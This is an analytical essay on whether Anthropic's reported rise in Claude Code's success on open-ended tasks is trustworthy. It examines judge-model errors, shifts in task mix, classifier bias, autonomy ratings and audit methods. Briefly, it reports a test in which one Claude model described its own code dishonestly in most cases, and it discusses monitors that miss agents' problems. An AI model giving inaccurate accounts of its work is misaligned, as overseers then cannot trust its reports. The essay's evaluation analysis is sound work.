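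Claude Code's users can notice when something is wrong. In spring 2026, some reported that Claude's responses had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces these reports to three changes Anthropic had made to its products. One changed the default amount of reasoning, another accidentally dropped Claude's earlier reasoning from a session, and the third added an instruction meant to make Claude less wordy. Users had found a real fault without knowing what had changed, but they were comparing many sessions with what they were used to, which is easier than spotting one wrong diagnosis.

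Some work leaves better evidence of success than the absence of a correction. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody examined every fix closely. But the number of errors fell by a factor of 1,000, and that result doesn't depend on anyone having reviewed the fixes.

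Anthropic's measure is therefore most believable for failures with an obvious symptom, such as a crash or an error message, and much less believable for a slow network or a training run that produces a slightly worse model. A separate rate for each kind of problem would be more useful than a single overall rate of 76%.

### The study of 400,000 sessions

Anthropic tried a stricter definition of success in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study covers all kinds of customer work, including writing and data analysis, but excludes sessions that run without a person taking part.

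One classifier uses the full session record to label whether the user succeeded, partially succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. A second checks for evidence of success, such as passing tests, code the user committed, or the user saying the work was right. A session counts as a *verified success* only if the first classifier labels it successful and the second finds at least one piece of hard evidence. A third checks for signs of trouble, such as errors, repeated attempts and pushback from the user.

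Anthropic also had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. The results below compare sessions from the same month that were similar in kind and value. "After trouble" means the record contained firm evidence that something had gone wrong.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
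| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

Here, the success rate depends far more on the scoring rule than on the user. For people with at least intermediate knowledge, Claude's success rate in the same sessions is about 30% or about 92%, depending on the rule. The 76% from Anthropic's own staff can't be compared directly with either figure because it uses a third rule and different people.

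Verified success is probably too strict a measure for open-ended troubleshooting. An engineer who asks why the network is slow may get a correct explanation and act on it outside the session, leaving no test or saved code as evidence. The measure also depends on whether people say they got what they wanted, because explicit confirmation counts as evidence. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to mention it when they get what they asked for. The same habit could skew the scores of a judge that reads sessions between Claude and Anthropic's staff.

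The link between knowledge and success may also be partly circular. Claude rated users as more expert if they gave precise directions, asked for the right checks, or corrected Claude more than it corrected them. Users who ask for tests will look more expert, and their sessions are also more likely to include a passing test. But novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require a test, so this circularity can't easily explain the whole gap.

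These results show a weakness in the rule behind the 76%. In the larger study, correcting Claude is a sign that the user knows the subject, and people who know the subject succeed more often. Under the internal rule, the same correction makes the session count as a failure. Claude's success rate therefore falls when an expert catches a wrong diagnosis and rises when a user who knows too little to catch it accepts it. If Anthropic's engineers are using Claude on systems they know less well, they would correct it less often for that reason alone.

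The study defines an abandoned session as one that ran into trouble, failed and produced no code. This definition misses an engineer who gives up after Claude has written 500 useless lines, and it wouldn't suit an investigation that needs no code. But the study shows that Anthropic can count abandoned sessions, so the company could also report them for the internal chart.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions in these sessions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to edit and which commands to run. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per request, or about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions. The person's share of the planning matters for scoring because an open-ended problem arrives without a test of success. If the engineer decides halfway through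 that the real test is whether response times return to normal, the engineer has resolved part of what made the problem hard, and the judge may not count this as a correction.

The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. Claude may have become better at debugging, or its code may have had fewer bugs, but the share could also have fallen because other work grew. For example, if 33 of 100 sessions were debugging in October and 33 of 174 were in April, the share would fall to 19% even though the number of debugging sessions stayed the same. Other uses did take up a larger share, with writing and data analysis rising from about 10% of sessions to 20%, and running and configuring software from 14% to 21%. Users may also have begun to fix bugs inside longer sessions that the classifier labeled as something else.

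### Earlier measures of success in use

Anthropic had already published success rates for a broader range of work, using data from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes the analysis, in which Claude read records of one million conversations in the company's chat app and one million requests sent by other programs through the API. On the API, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Its success rate there fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. In the chat app, Anthropic estimated that it would fall to 50% for tasks of about 19 hours.

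Anthropic attributes the difference to people in a chat being able to correct Claude and try again. The two groups of users probably also bring different tasks, so corrections may not account for all of it. But if they account for even half, human help improved the results a great deal. This earlier measure counted sessions that a person had rescued as successes for Claude, which the internal Claude Code measure does not. Putting the two on one graph would therefore compare what people achieved with Claude to what Claude achieved without being corrected.

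In an earlier internal survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work, and fixing code errors was one of the two most common uses. Troubleshooting was therefore a large part of their use, but the survey doesn't show how much of the open-ended tier it made up. That tier could also include designing a new tool or exploring a research idea, so the 76% is not purely a troubleshooting rate.

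### How far to trust the judge

A judge model can be accurate when it has a reference answer to compare with, as SREGym's judge does. Anthropic's judge has no reference answer for a new problem, so it has to determine from the record whether the agent was right, which may be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

The study of 400,000 sessions includes some checks on similar classifiers. Automatic records showed that code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions a classifier labeled as creating or modifying code. This supports the labels for types of work, but judging whether a diagnosis was right is much harder than judging whether code changed. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with an expert, because the same confident but mistaken explanation can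 lead both models to the wrong label. Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

Claude's record as a code reviewer is a more direct test of whether it can find mistakes. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and estimated that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. That is impressive, since the company's engineers had missed all of them. But the false passes in open-ended work are also mistakes that an engineer missed, and if Claude is no better at finding them as a judge than it was as a reviewer, most will still be counted as successes.

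The agent's own account of its work can also mislead a judge. In Anthropic's test of how often its models describe their code dishonestly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 65.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time, according to Digital Applied (2026), which took the figures from Anthropic's system card. The test doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. But Sonnet 4.6 dates from the middle of the period on Anthropic's chart, so a judge that trusted the agent's closing summary could have passed a lot of bad work. A judge should give much more weight to the output of commands, which the agent can't easily distort.

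Using Claude to judge Claude adds the risk that both models share the same errors. If both learned the same wrong account of how a network switch behaves, the judge will accept the agent's wrong explanation. The judge might also prefer answers written in its own style. Anthropic checked for bias in a separate study where Claude compared models' suggested next steps with those of human researchers. In 127 cases where the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. That judge didn't automatically favor models, but it could see how the work had turned out, and it was choosing between two options rather than looking for a hidden mistake.

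The judge may have changed as well. If Anthropic replaced it with a newer Claude model during the period, a more lenient or stricter judge could make the rise look larger or smaller than it was. Rescoring the November sessions with the judge used in May would be an easy way to check.

The best check would be for engineers to review a random sample of open-ended sessions a month or two later, once they know whether the fixes lasted. The sample could be small. If they reviewed 150 sessions that the judge had passed and found that 10% had actually failed, the margin of error would be about five points either way. They should also review some sessions that the judge failed, and run a judge from another company on the same sample to see whether it matters that the judge and the agent come from the same model family.

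Outsiders could help with this without seeing confidential work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude's use. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups only totals and averages. A similar arrangement could produce the number of open-ended sessions, the share that users abandoned, and the rate at which engineers overruled the judge.

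## Reading a rise over several months

Anthropic's success rate on open-ended tasks rose from about 26% in November 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic didn't give each new model the same tasks, so the rise may not be due only to improvements in Claude. The company's engineers brought different problems every week and gained six months of practice with agents, and the company kept changing the software around the model. Any of these changes could have moved the rate by itself.

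### Easier tasks or a better model

Suppose open-ended tasks come in two kinds, and Claude solves 90% of the easier ones and 10% of the harder ones throughout the period. If *e* is the share of easier tasks, the overall success rate is 0.9*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*). This is 26% when 20% of the tasks are easier and 76% when 82.5% are. A change in the task mix could therefore produce the whole rise even if the model hadn't improved.

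A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a real improvement. In the second case below, the model's success rate rises 30 points on both kinds of task, but the overall rate hardly changes because engineers start giving the model mostly harder tasks.

| Case | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Share of easier tasks | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix changes | 90%, then 90% | 10%, then 10% | 20%, then 82.5% | 26%, then 76% |
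| The mix hides the gain | 50%, then 80% | 10%, then 40% | 80%, then 10% | 42%, then 44% |
| Both change | 50%, then 90% | 10%, then 55% | 40%, then 60% | 26%, then 76% |

The third case is more realistic. Weighting the gain on each kind of task by that kind's average share over the two months attributes 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 45 = 42.5 of the 50 points to the model's improvement and the other 7.5 to the shift toward easier tasks. So a fairly large change in the mix can have a modest effect, provided the model is also improving.

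In the first case, if engineers brought 80 harder tasks every month, the number of easier ones would have to grow from 20 to 377. Agents' workloads have grown quickly, so this could have happened, but nearly all the growth would have to be in vague, easy problems. Success rates also rose within the trivial, routine and substantial tiers, so tasks would have had to become easier within every tier at once.

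Anthropic notes that changes in workload can cause "short-term fluctuations" in the rates, but this understates the problem. A reader can see a fluctuation on the chart because the rate goes up and then comes back down. If the mix of work drifts slowly in one direction for six months, the result looks like progress.

### What engineers hand over as they trust the agent more

An engineer who has watched Claude solve a few awkward crashes will probably give it a harder one next time, so the mix of tasks gets harder. Data on Claude Code's customers provide some evidence of this. Anthropic estimated what their tasks would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The value of tasks that involved fixing something rose by about 32%. A higher price usually means longer or more skilled work, but these are coarse estimates made by a model,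 and customers may not behave like Anthropic's staff.

Trust can also make the mix of tasks easier. In a survey of how people use AI at work, METR (2026) describes a substitution effect, in which people take on tasks that AI does quickly or well but that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Anthropic's staff likewise use Claude to build exploratory tools and to clean up old problems that nobody had found time for. A request for an exploratory tool could easily count as open-ended, since nobody has specified what the tool should do, yet an engineer who only wanted a rough version will be easy to satisfy.

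Engineers may also learn which problems Claude can't solve and stop bringing them. The success rate would then rise even though Claude was no better at those problems than before.

For work that engineers would have done anyway, the shift toward harder tasks seems more likely, because people normally give harder work to a colleague who keeps succeeding. The extra tasks shift the mix toward easier work, and there could be many of them. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show which effect was larger among its staff.

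Workloads can change fast. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people had returned from the holidays with tightly defined work instead of hobby projects, and that the number of users had doubled by mid-February. Comparing one month in winter with one in spring could pick up differences like these.

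### Sorting tasks after the fact

The open-ended rate also depends on which sessions go into the open-ended tier. For an earlier version of the measure, Anthropic used Claude both to sort the sessions and to judge them. If the sorting changes, the rates can change even when the sessions stay the same.

Moving tasks between tiers can even raise the success rate in both without any improvement in the work. Suppose 40 of 100 substantial tasks succeed, and 10 of 50 open-ended ones. A new classifier then reclassifies 30 of the substantial tasks, including 9 successes, as open-ended. The substantial rate goes from 40% to 44% (31 of 70), and the open-ended rate goes from 20% to 24% (19 of 80). Both rates rise because the tasks that moved had a 30% success rate, which is lower than the substantial tier's original rate and higher than the open-ended tier's.

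But sorting alone can't explain Anthropic's chart, because it can't change how many sessions succeed overall. In September 2025, even the trivial tier succeeded less than 80% of the time, and the routine tier succeeded about 65% of the time. By May, every tier succeeded at least 76% of the time. For these to be the same results sorted differently, at least 73% of the sessions would have to be trivial under the September sorting, and more than 70% of them would have to be substantial or open-ended under the May sorting. No reasonable classifier would move that many simple tasks, such as fixing an export button, into the harder tiers.

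Hindsight is a subtler problem. A classifier that reads the whole session can mistake an open-ended problem for a routine one because Claude solved it, and this bias gets worse as the agent improves. Suppose engineers bring Claude 100 truly open-ended problems each month. In November Claude solves 30, and the classifier moves a third of those to a lower tier because they look simple in hindsight. The recorded success rate is 20 out of 90, or 22%. In May Claude solves 80, and the classifier moves half of those, so the recorded rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. The true gain is 50 points, but the recorded gain is about 44 because the classifier removed more of the successes from the top tier in May.

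The classifier can also err in the other direction, because a failed session may look like a routine request. If an engineer gives up after two messages, the record is short and contains no substantial investigation. Suppose 50 of 100 open-ended sessions fail, and the classifier mistakes 30 of those failures for routine requests. The recorded success rate is then 50 out of 70, or 71%, instead of 50%. If the classifier started making this mistake between November and May, the recorded rate would rise by 21 points without any change in the agent.

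Sorting by the opening request would avoid both biases. A short request often doesn't reveal how hard the problem is, but the resulting sorting errors affect successes and failures alike, so they are less likely to create a false trend.

### Tools, computing and users

Anthropic describes its harness, Claude Code, as improving daily. Guidance and harnesses made large differences on OpenRCA's cases, where GPT-5.2 solved between 14% and 42% depending on the written instructions. It is particularly hard to separate the effect of a new model from that of a new harness when a company changes both at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra together with a new way for its Codex agent to keep and retrieve information once a session grows too long for the model to hold. Earlier models had to summarize their work instead, and a summary could leave out a detail from the third hour of debugging that the agent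 needed in the tenth. An engineer who switched to Astra that week got both improvements and couldn't tell how much each one helped.

A company that wants to know how much troubleshooting it can delegate should count gains from the harness, because it benefits from those as well as from better models. An estimate of how quickly models are improving should exclude them.

More computing per task could also raise the rate, since an agent that works for longer can test more hypotheses. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of Claude Code's turns (stretches of work between a person's messages) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so typical tasks weren't getting much more time, though open-ended ones may well have been among the exceptions. Anthropic points out that the growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests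 that people were letting Claude run for longer as well as using better models.

The amount of text a model produces is a better measure of computing than time, because a faster model does more in each minute. On a test with 262 programs to reverse-engineer, OpenAI gave each model four attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, but Astra produced about a quarter as much text, so more computing, measured by output length, can't explain the gain. Anthropic could also publish output lengths for its open-ended sessions.

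An increase in users' skill is a weaker explanation. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 customer sessions, the gap between novices and the most successful groups was about 18 points for verified success and 15 points for at least partial success. Replacing every novice with an expert would therefore produce only about a third of a 50-point rise, and Anthropic's engineers were not novices in November. However, the study measured users' knowledge of the subject, and users can also get better at working with agents.

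Practice with agents might even lower the rate under Anthropic's rule that a session fails if the user has to correct Claude. New Claude Code users interrupt about 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupt about 9%. If interruptions were independent, a four-turn session would have an 81% chance of no interruption with a new user and a 69% chance with an experienced one. Experienced users also let Claude run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing context or corrections, though not every interruption is a correction.

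Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These two changes may not be independent evidence of improvement. If the judge was already failing sessions that needed corrections, a drop in interventions would raise the success rate whatever caused the drop.

### A judge that makes mistakes

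A judge model can fail a session that succeeded, or pass one that failed. Let *s* be the true success rate, *t* the share of successes the judge passes, and *f* the share of failures it passes. Then:

observed rate = *t* · *s* + *f* · (1 − *s*)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from the same equation. Solving it for the true rate gives:

*s* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

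*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common something is from the results of an imperfect test.

Here is what the formula gives for Anthropic's two figures under different assumptions about the judge:

| The judge | True rate in November | True rate in May |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 26% | 76% |
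| Passes 95% of successes and 20% of failures in both months | 8% | About 75% |
| Passes 95% of successes, but goes from passing 10% of failures to passing 40% | About 19% | About 65% |
| Passes 10% of failures, but goes from passing 60% of successes to passing 95% | 32% | About 78% |

In the second row, the judge's error rates are the same in both months, which makes the improvement look smaller than it was because the recorded rise is the true rise multiplied by (*t* − *f*), which can't be more than 1. So if Anthropic's judge was equally accurate throughout, Claude's true success rate rose by at least 50 points.

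A constant judge also can't have passed more than 26% of failed attempts, because the measured success rate in November would then have been above 26% even if Claude had failed every attempt.

The recorded rise can exaggerate the true one only if the judge's error rates changed. In the third row, the judge becomes much more lenient about failures, perhaps because Claude's remaining mistakes are harder to see or because engineers no longer check its work closely. The true rise is then about 47 points, only slightly less than the recorded one. The recorded May rate of 76% is further off, since the true rate is 11 points lower.

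The fourth row is the effect of impatience. In November, engineers may often have taken over too early, so sessions Claude would have solved counted as failures. As they learned to wait, *t* would rise, which would also make the improvement look slightly larger than it was.

The judge would have to become drastically worse for changes in its errors to produce the whole rise. If Claude's true rate had been 20% throughout and the judge always passed 95% of successes, *f* would have to go from about 9% to 71%. Judges that bad exist. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that monitored agents carrying out transactions and caught only about 20% of problems, though that figure counts patterns of problems rather than individual cases. A change from nearly the best to nearly the worst in six months is much harder to believe. If it happened, the most likely cause is that Anthropic replaced the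 judge with a different model or rewrote its instructions.

Even an unchanged judge can be more accurate about one model than another. Fiedler measured *t* − *f* for two judges on answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard exam for AI models. On math, the better judge scored 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, but on biology it scored 0.18 for Gemma's and 0.53 for Qwen's. Favoritism doesn't seem to explain the biology gap, even though this judge was itself a Gemma model, because a Mistral judge showed a similar gap, with 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

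Differences like these can badly distort a comparison. On the math questions, the Mistral judge's scores put the two models 4.6 points apart, when the real gap was 0.3 points in the other direction. Fiedler also found that correcting the scores could make the comparison worse if the correction applied one estimate of the judge's errors to both models. In one case, the corrected scores put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

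This applies to Anthropic's chart because it covers six models. Suppose the company had checked its judge in November, found that it passed 95% of successes and 10% of failures, and used those figures to correct the May result. It would have estimated the true success rate at 78%. If the judge was passing 40% of failures by May, the true rate was 65%.

### Separating the model from everything else

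Anthropic could test most of these explanations with data it presumably already has.

The easiest way to check how much a change of judge contributed to the rise is to have one judge score the sessions from both months, or better, to have both the old and new judges do so. If the November judge scored the November sessions at 26% and the May sessions at 70%, and the May judge scored them at 35% and 76%, the change of judge would account for 6 to 9 of the 50 points. Rescoring mainly requires computing and keeping the session records. But the engineers' behavior in those sessions stays the same, so rescoring can't show whether a correction in November was necessary, or whether the absence of one in May meant the work was right.

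A company also needs to notice when a judge's standards drift. An Anthropic engineer who built an AI evaluator for web designs gave it examples with detailed scores, and its judgments then drifted less from one round to the next. For troubleshooting, a team could keep about 50 sessions whose outcomes it knows for certain and test every new judge on them before using it.

**Reporting each kind of task separately would reveal most changes in the mix.** Anthropic could split the open-ended tier into crashes, slowdowns, bad training runs and new tools, then combine the separate rates using the same weights every month. In the case where the overall rate rose only from 42% to 44%, weighting easier and harder tasks equally would show a rise from 30% to 60%. This takes almost no extra work, but rates for small categories are noisy. It also works only if the classifier sorts sessions the same way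 each month, and it doesn't correct for tasks getting easier within a category.

**Auditing a sample by hand** is the only direct way to measure the judge's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an idea of the sample size required. People labeled 164 pairs of review comments as similar or different, and the classifier correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 different ones. The researchers used these results to correct the classifier's counts over 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same across the whole set, which they call plausible but untested for comparisons between two human reviewers.

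An audit of troubleshooting sessions would take longer, because an engineer has to find out what really happened in each one. Reviewers would have to audit both November and May, for the reason Fiedler gives. If they checked 100 real failures from one month and found that the judge had passed 20, the margin of error on *f* would be about eight percentage points either way. Failures were common in November, so reviewers would need only about 110 sessions to find 100. By May, failures might have been only a quarter of sessions, so reviewers would need about 400. At an hour per session, the two audits would take one engineer about three months. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to choose the mix of cases that people label so that the same effort gives a more precise result.

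**Replaying old tasks with new models** holds the tasks constant and removes the engineer's growing skill from the comparison. The company can also run the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old one. Rebuilding a system that somebody has since repaired is difficult, and for a crash across tens of thousands of jobs, it may take more work than the original investigation. The company also has to keep the solution out of the new model's training data and any files the model can search.

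Large-scale replays are practical when the tasks are easier to simulate. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in a simulation that compared misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds. A similar simulation could count successful repairs.

When a new model arrives, a company could spend a few weeks **assigning models to sessions at random**. The tasks, tools, users and dates would then be the same on average for each model. The company would need around 320 sessions per model to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 66% and 76%. However, some engineers with a live outage would get the weaker model, and they might refuse.

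METR had this problem in its experiments on how much AI speeds up software developers. METR (2026) reported that some developers kept work out of the study because they expected AI to make it faster. Lower pay may also have changed who took part, and METR concluded that its later data were "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up had grown. Engineers choosing between two versions of Claude would have less reason to avoid the experiment than developers who might have to work without AI at all. The company could still guard against the problem by assigning the version after the engineer has written the request.

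### How much fixed tests add

Fixed tests rule out some explanations for a rise. On Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. The task didn't get easier between those results, and no user helped. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that the comparison between models is more informative. The results are also evidence only about well-specified work.

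Anthropic compared the next steps models proposed with the ones researchers had chosen, in a kind of replay that was much closer to open-ended troubleshooting. The main part used 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Some of these sessions were investigations of training runs that kept crashing. Anthropic showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A Claude judge then compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

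Because the moments were the same, this 13-point gain can't come from easier tasks, different sorting or more skilled users. But it is only about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, so luck could account for a good part of it. The judge may also have been better at assessing one model's suggestions than the other's.

Small improvements at each step can add up, so a 13-point gain in choosing the next step doesn't imply a 13-point gain in solving the whole problem. If an open-ended problem takes ten steps and one bad step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 87.4% of the time will succeed 26% of the time, and one that gets each step right 97.3% of the time will succeed 76% of the time. On a task with only one step, the same improvement raises the success rate by about 10 points. This resembles Anthropic's chart, where the hardest tier rose the most. Real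 agents can often recover from a bad step, so this only illustrates how a 50-point rise could come from a model that had become moderately more reliable.

OpenAI's 41 bugs are the best fixed set for this purpose. GPT-6 Astra did clearly better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one company's models got better at debugging in 2026 without any change in the task mix. That result doesn't show how much Claude improved between November and May.

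A fixed set of tasks also needs fixed grading. In its July system card, OpenAI used the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 browser security flaws. It later found that the grader couldn't reliably detect whether an agent had triggered the intended flaw, which limited how high any score could go. OpenAI replaced the grader with an agent that audits the attempt and checks whether repairing the intended code stops the exploit. A difference between July and September scores could therefore be partly due to the change in grader. The solution is to rerun the older model whenever the grading changes.

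Broader evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's outside review estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. By any of these figures, the models were still improving at least as fast as before.

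None of this necessarily applies to problems without a clear answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that progress had accelerated, but it warns that the speed-up may not have been the same on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Companies can train models much more easily on tasks that a program can grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

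The fixed tests make it very unlikely that the rise came only from engineers giving Claude easier problems. Most of the 50-point rise probably reflects better models and better tools, because any other single explanation would require an implausibly large change. But several moderate changes in the same direction could still account for 10 or 20 points. Replaying a few hundred sessions would measure the real gain better than adding any amount of new data to the chart.

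## Judging how much the agent did on its own

An agent that fixes more faults than it did six months ago may still need just as much help. Under Anthropic's rule, a session fails if the user has to correct Claude, but an engineer can also help in ways that don't count as corrections, such as spotting the problem, narrowing it down in the first message, approving commands or checking the fix afterward. Judging how much the agent did on its own requires asking about each kind of help separately.

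### Six questions about one crash

The table shows where an evaluator could find the answers and what Anthropic has published about the crash that hit tens of thousands of training jobs.

| Question | Where to look | The training-job crash |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the problem? | The first alert or complaint | Anthropic doesn't say, but the incident was under way before Claude joined |
| Who chose to work on it? | The opening request | An engineer |
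| Who supplied context and access? | The opening request, attached files and the agent's permissions | The engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Anthropic doesn't say what the text contained |
| Who picked each next step? | Messages between the agent's commands, and any commands the user refused | Apparently Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether the engineer made suggestions |
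| Who checked the result? | The last commands in the session and any later review | Claude reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person repeated either check |
| Who would have caught a failure? | Monitoring, and what happened after earlier wrong fixes | Anthropic doesn't say |

Claude seems to have done most of the investigation, which is impressive, but the missing details could change that assessment a lot. If the text was only an error message, Claude had to work out for itself that the upgrade mattered. If it was a colleague's note that the crashes began right after the upgrade, Claude could start with whatever the upgrade had changed.

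The last question is the hardest, because an evaluator can't answer it from a successful session, in which there was no mistake to catch. They would need to look at similar sessions in which the agent was wrong and see who found out and how long it took. The answer also depends on the type of failure. Thousands of failing jobs would have made it obvious within minutes if Claude's fix hadn't stopped the crashes. But if the fix had stopped them and also switched off a check that another team relied on, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

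Anthropic has described another repair in which the human's role at the end is clearer. Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy the fix, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). How much this protected against mistakes depends on what the engineer checked before agreeing, since someone who reads only Claude's summary will miss any mistake that Claude missed.

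Agents may also begin to notice problems before people do. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks. An agent that spots, investigates and repairs a failing run has done more on its own than one that joins after an engineer has noticed the crash, even if both make the same repair.

### A single autonomy level

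Companies usually report autonomy as one level instead of six answers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Its scale comes from Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. AI "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI does the work without people.

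Anthropic estimated Claude's autonomy by kind of work rather than by session. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge assigned each kind a level of autonomy. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

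The training-job crash looks like a case of AI leading, because Claude did most of the work from a broad request. But the definition assumes that a person supervised, and Anthropic doesn't say how closely anyone did. Claude could be rated at the same level whether the engineer read every command or none of them.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, also criticizes single scales, which he thinks merge questions that people should keep apart. He would ask what level of autonomy a task deserves and what verification makes that level defensible. These questions suit troubleshooting, where letting an agent restart a test server on its own requires very little checking, but letting it change a setting across a whole cluster requires a lot.

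### Can Claude pick a better next step?

Choosing the next check is a large part of troubleshooting, so Anthropic's comparison of next steps is useful evidence of how much Claude could do alone. The comparison used 129 moments when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour. Each model saw only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. A Claude judge that knew how the session had ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion over the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

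These results don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so a colleague looking at the same problem afresh would probably also win more than half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, and uses the researcher's choice as a baseline for comparing models. It would help to know how often a second researcher wins when given the same records, because if that figure were 80%, Mythos Preview's 64% would look rather poor.

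The selection causes two other problems. Every session in the set eventually recovered from its detour, so the test leaves out investigations that never did, which may be the ones where a better step would have mattered most. The researchers were also already working with Claude, and some may have taken the detour because Claude suggested it. A model similar to the one they used would be likely to suggest it again, which would lower the scores of models from that period and make later ones look better by comparison.

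The judge knows what caused the crash, which helps it avoid favoring suggestions that sounded clever but led nowhere. But this hindsight also makes it easy to mistake a reasonable suggestion that happened to be wrong for bad judgment.

Suppose that in each of ten similar sessions, the evidence suggests a 70% chance of a memory shortage and a 30% chance of a network fault, and either check takes ten minutes. The researcher should check memory first. In about three of the sessions, the fault will turn out to be in the network, and the memory check will look like wasted time. If Anthropic selects only those three, a model that always picks the network will win every comparison, even though it would have been wrong in the other seven.

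Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, either, so the judge had to guess what they would have led to, while already knowing the result of the researcher's step. In a crash investigation, a sensible-looking check can fail because a log is missing or the crash won't repeat, and a model that only proposes the check never has to deal with these problems.

### What the control set fixes

Anthropic's control set consists of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge doesn't simply prefer models' suggestions, because it chose them only about 20% of the time in this set.

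The control set doesn't remove the effect of hindsight. Strong moves are often ones that worked, so a judge that favored whatever matched the outcome would choose the researcher in the control set and the model in the detours, and so would a judge that was good at assessing the reasoning. To tell the two judges apart, Anthropic would need moments where a sensible step didn't help or a careless guess happened to work.

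The control set does help estimate what would happen if the model picked every step. Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to take a detour and 20% when about to make a strong move. If *q* is the share of moves that are detours, the model's overall win rate is 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*). If one move in ten is a detour, that rate is about 24%. The model would win more than half of all moves only if detours made up more than two-thirds of them.

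This calculation is rough and probably a little unfair to the model. If the model suggests the same strong move as the researcher, its suggestion isn't better, but following it would do no harm. The 20% is also Anthropic's figure for its models as a group, and Mythos Preview may have done better than the others. Still, the two results together suggest that this generation of models was more useful as a second opinion for a stuck researcher than as a replacement for the researcher at every step.

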